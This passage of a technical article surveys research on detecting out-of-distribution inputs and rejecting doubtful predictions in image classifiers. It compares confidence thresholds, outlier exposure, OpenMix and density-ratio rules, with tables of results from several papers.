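A language model that classifies how two sentences relate did even worse. It accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, which is based on image captions, and 82.6% from QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia. A detector with random scores would accept 95%. But SNLI uses the same labels as the training data, so accepting its pairs is a mistake only if the user wants to detect a change of source.

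*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) shows that confidence can fail even if the classifier is perfect. A classifier trained only on known classes learns the probability of each class given that the input is known. In the table, the serin is the only unknown bird, and the first four number columns give the true probabilities for two pictures.

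| Picture | Goldfinch | Siskin | Greenfinch | Serin | Confidence of a perfect three-class network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch in poor light | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Small streaky bird | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The second picture probably shows a serin, but the network rescales the remaining 0.20 across the three finches, so its highest confidence is 0.18/0.20 = 0.90. A confidence threshold would therefore reject the known finch before the likely serin. Narasimhan and his co-authors prove that in some cases no confidence threshold gives the same decisions as the best possible detector.

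### Do the usual remedies answer the objection?

Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using the 597 outlier classes from OpenOOD v1.5. It improved detection on most sets of unknown classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy on the known classes, by more than 10% under covariate shift (corrupted pictures and other collections of the same classes). This is worse than a loss of confidence, because changing the detection threshold cannot correct a wrong label. The experiment used one architecture and one set of outliers. In Lee and Cheon's experiments, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on unshifted CIFAR-100 pictures by only one point, so the loss may depend heavily on the set-up and the test pictures.

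An extra class for unknown inputs worked only when the training outliers resembled the later unknowns. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, detected bottles and cans as unknown. It had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, but unknown classes do not become less likely. In a three-class experiment, a Bayesian output layer got worse at detection with more training data.

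Larger networks reduce the problem slowly. To estimate the best possible result from a network's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both known and unknown pictures. With features from the largest network, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points below 100% on the hardest set. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

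A density model of the known inputs doesn't solve the problem either, because detection requires the ratio of the known and unknown densities, and known inputs alone supply only the first. In one of their examples, known inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Inputs at −2 and 2 have the same density under the known distribution. But an input at −2 is about 400 times as common among known inputs as among unknown ones, while an input at 2 is about seven times as common among unknown inputs.

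Confidence can still be a useful signal, even though the objection rules it out as a general measure of novelty. A threshold that accepts 66.5% of unknown pictures still rejects about a third of them, while also rejecting 5% of the known ones, and plain confidence did much better than chance on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. Li and colleagues advise users to decide first whether they want a system to recognise shifted inputs or to flag them. For detection, they recommend methods that at least aim to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution.

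### Adding a density score

That probability fits directly into the cost rule. Let q again be the probability that an input is in-distribution, and let c be the chance that the predicted label is right if it is. If unknown inputs count as errors, the label is right with probability q × c. With costs of 5 and 1, the rule becomes

accept if q × c > 0.80

A picture with q = 0.9 needs c above 0.89 to avoid review. If q is below 0.80, the system should send the picture to review however confident the classifier is. In the table of two birds, the streaky one has q = 0.20 and c = 0.90, so its predicted name has an 18% chance of being right.

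Narasimhan and colleagues derive a more general rule with separate costs for each kind of error:

reject if A × (1 − c) + B × p(x|out)/p(x|in) > C

A is the penalty for a wrong label on a known input, and C is the penalty for rejecting a known input. B combines the penalty for accepting an unknown input with how common such inputs are. Rejecting an unknown input carries no penalty in this version. The formula reduces to Chow's rule if B is zero and to a threshold on the density ratio if A is zero. When both are positive, it is a confidence threshold that rises as the input looks less familiar.

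They published this rule two years before Li and colleagues raised their objection. The rule answers the conceptual part of the objection because it treats doubt about the label and doubt about whether the input is familiar as separate quantities. But applying it still requires estimating the density ratio, usually without examples of the unknown inputs.

The experiments show how much the results depend on that estimate. Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the ratio with one of two scores that can be computed from any trained network. One is the magnitude of the network's feature vector. The other, the residual, measures how much of that vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Half the test inputs were unknown, and accepting one of them counted three times as much as a mistake on a known input. The table gives the average weighted error over all rejection rates, so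 lower is better.

| Known classes | Unknown inputs | Confidence alone | With feature size | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.318 | 0.223 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.461 |
| ImageNet | Faces | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.162 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.220 | 0.270 | 0.252 |

In this experiment, adding feature size to confidence improved detection on all five sets of unknown inputs for the CIFAR-100 network but made it worse on all eight sets for the ImageNet network. The residual helped on five of those eight. A theoretically optimal rule can therefore perform worse than confidence alone if its density score is poor.

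Li and colleagues reached a similar result by adding a feature-distance score to confidence. The sum detected textures better for some networks but had no clear advantage on two other datasets.

Unlabelled inputs collected while the system is in use can provide a better estimate. Narasimhan and colleagues trained one version of their method on a mix of known and unknown inputs. When the unknown inputs came from the same source as the test inputs, this version had the lowest cost on five of seven sets, even though unknown inputs made up only 10% of the mix. In another test, unknown inputs made up 90% of the mix but came from a different source, and the versions trained only on known inputs often did better.

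### Ordinary mistakes and unknown inputs

A system that sends doubtful predictions to a reviewer doesn't always need to know why they are doubtful. The reviewer should see both the misnamed siskin and the serin. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that systems should reject both kinds of failure, and shows that training to detect one can make the other harder to detect.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without outlier exposure, then checked how well confidence separated correct predictions from mistakes on known classes. Outlier exposure made this separation worse for all three architectures on both datasets. The table gives results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. For mistakes, FPR95 is the share accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. The last column averages over six sets of unknown images.

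| Method | FPR95 for mistakes | FPR95 for unknown inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 43.3% | 51.7% |
| Maximum logit | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Energy | 53.9% | 34.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 46.9% | 5.3% |
| OpenMix | 39.6% | 39.7% |

The maximum logit and energy scores also improve detection of unknown inputs but make mistakes harder to detect. Zhu and his co-authors explain the effect of outlier exposure by comparing it with label smoothing. Uniform targets for outliers pack the known examples of each class into a tighter cluster, which leaves more room outside it for unknown inputs. But mistakes are also known inputs and lie close to the correct predictions, so a tighter cluster makes the two harder to separate. Outlier exposure also lowered confidence on correctly classified pictures.

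OpenMix blends pictures of known classes with outliers, as MixOE does, but gives the outlier's share of the target to an extra class. A blend that is 70% goldfinch gets 0.70 for "goldfinch" and 0.30 for the extra class. MixOE would spread that 0.30 evenly over the known classes. At test time, OpenMix uses the largest probability among the known classes as its confidence.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the two ingredients separately. Blends with MixOE's softened targets raised FPR95 for mistakes from 43.3% to 61.8%, and from 65.7% to 72.9% on CIFAR-100. An extra class with unblended outliers lowered the 43.3% to 40.0%. A target that falls smoothly towards uniform can therefore make confidence a worse guide to ordinary mistakes. The experiment did not test these targets on unknown inputs.

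OpenMix is better than plain confidence at both tasks, but it accepts more than seven times as many unknown inputs as outlier exposure does. The choice between OpenMix and outlier exposure depends on how common unknown inputs are. The table estimates how many wrong predictions each method would accept among 10,000 inputs, assuming that outlier exposure leaves the network's accuracy at 94.3% and ignoring the small difference between the two 95% thresholds.

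| Share of unknown inputs | Outlier exposure | OpenMix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 237 |
| 10% | 293 | 576 |

The two methods perform equally well when about 2% of inputs are unknown. These figures apply only to unknown pictures like those in the test, most of which look very different from CIFAR-10 images.

In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), networks trained with wrong labels gave low confidence to about 93% of their mistakes on known classes, and many of these mistakes scored in the same range as unknown inputs. They count as false alarms if a detector should flag only unknown inputs, but the overlap does no harm if the system sends both mistakes and unknown inputs to a reviewer.

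The cause of a failure matters again if the system's response depends on it. *Open-world Machine Learning* describes systems that group rejected inputs into new classes and then learn them. Misnamed siskins among the rejected pictures could end up in the new "serin" class. Such a system needs a separate estimate of q, because confidence alone can't distinguish a difficult known bird from an unfamiliar one.

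### What can be learned from known inputs alone

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask when a learner that trains only on known inputs can, in principle, detect unknown ones. They call detection learnable if, with enough examples, the learner can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate. When known and unknown inputs overlap, even the best detector makes some errors.

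Detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown inputs occupy separate regions. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the training data don't determine whether a gap belongs to known or unknown inputs. Detection becomes learnable if the two regions are always more than some fixed distance τ apart. The learner can then accept every input within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unknown input, and with more examples the accepted region grows to include nearly all known inputs.

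If the region of known inputs also has a limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can state in advance how many examples are enough. Without that limit, the learner still succeeds eventually, but no single number of examples works for every case. Detection is also learnable without a fixed gap if the regions don't overlap and the density of either known or unknown inputs can't change faster than a fixed rate. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove, in a "no free lunch" theorem, that no fixed number of examples is enough if the possible pairs of regions are too varied.

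Covering the input space can take an enormous number of examples. Ten intervals of length 0.1 cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 1 takes 10¹⁵ small cubes whose opposite corners are 0.1 apart. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 dimensions, so practical detectors measure distance between a network's features instead. The gap then has to exist between the features, and in the earlier ResNet example there was none between cats and dogs.

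With a fixed gap, the yes/no rule based on τ is enough for detection, and graded confidence has no advantage. A car may well be far enough from every finch for such a rule to work. For the serin, nobody can confirm the gap from photographs of known finches alone, because the gap also depends on where the serins lie.
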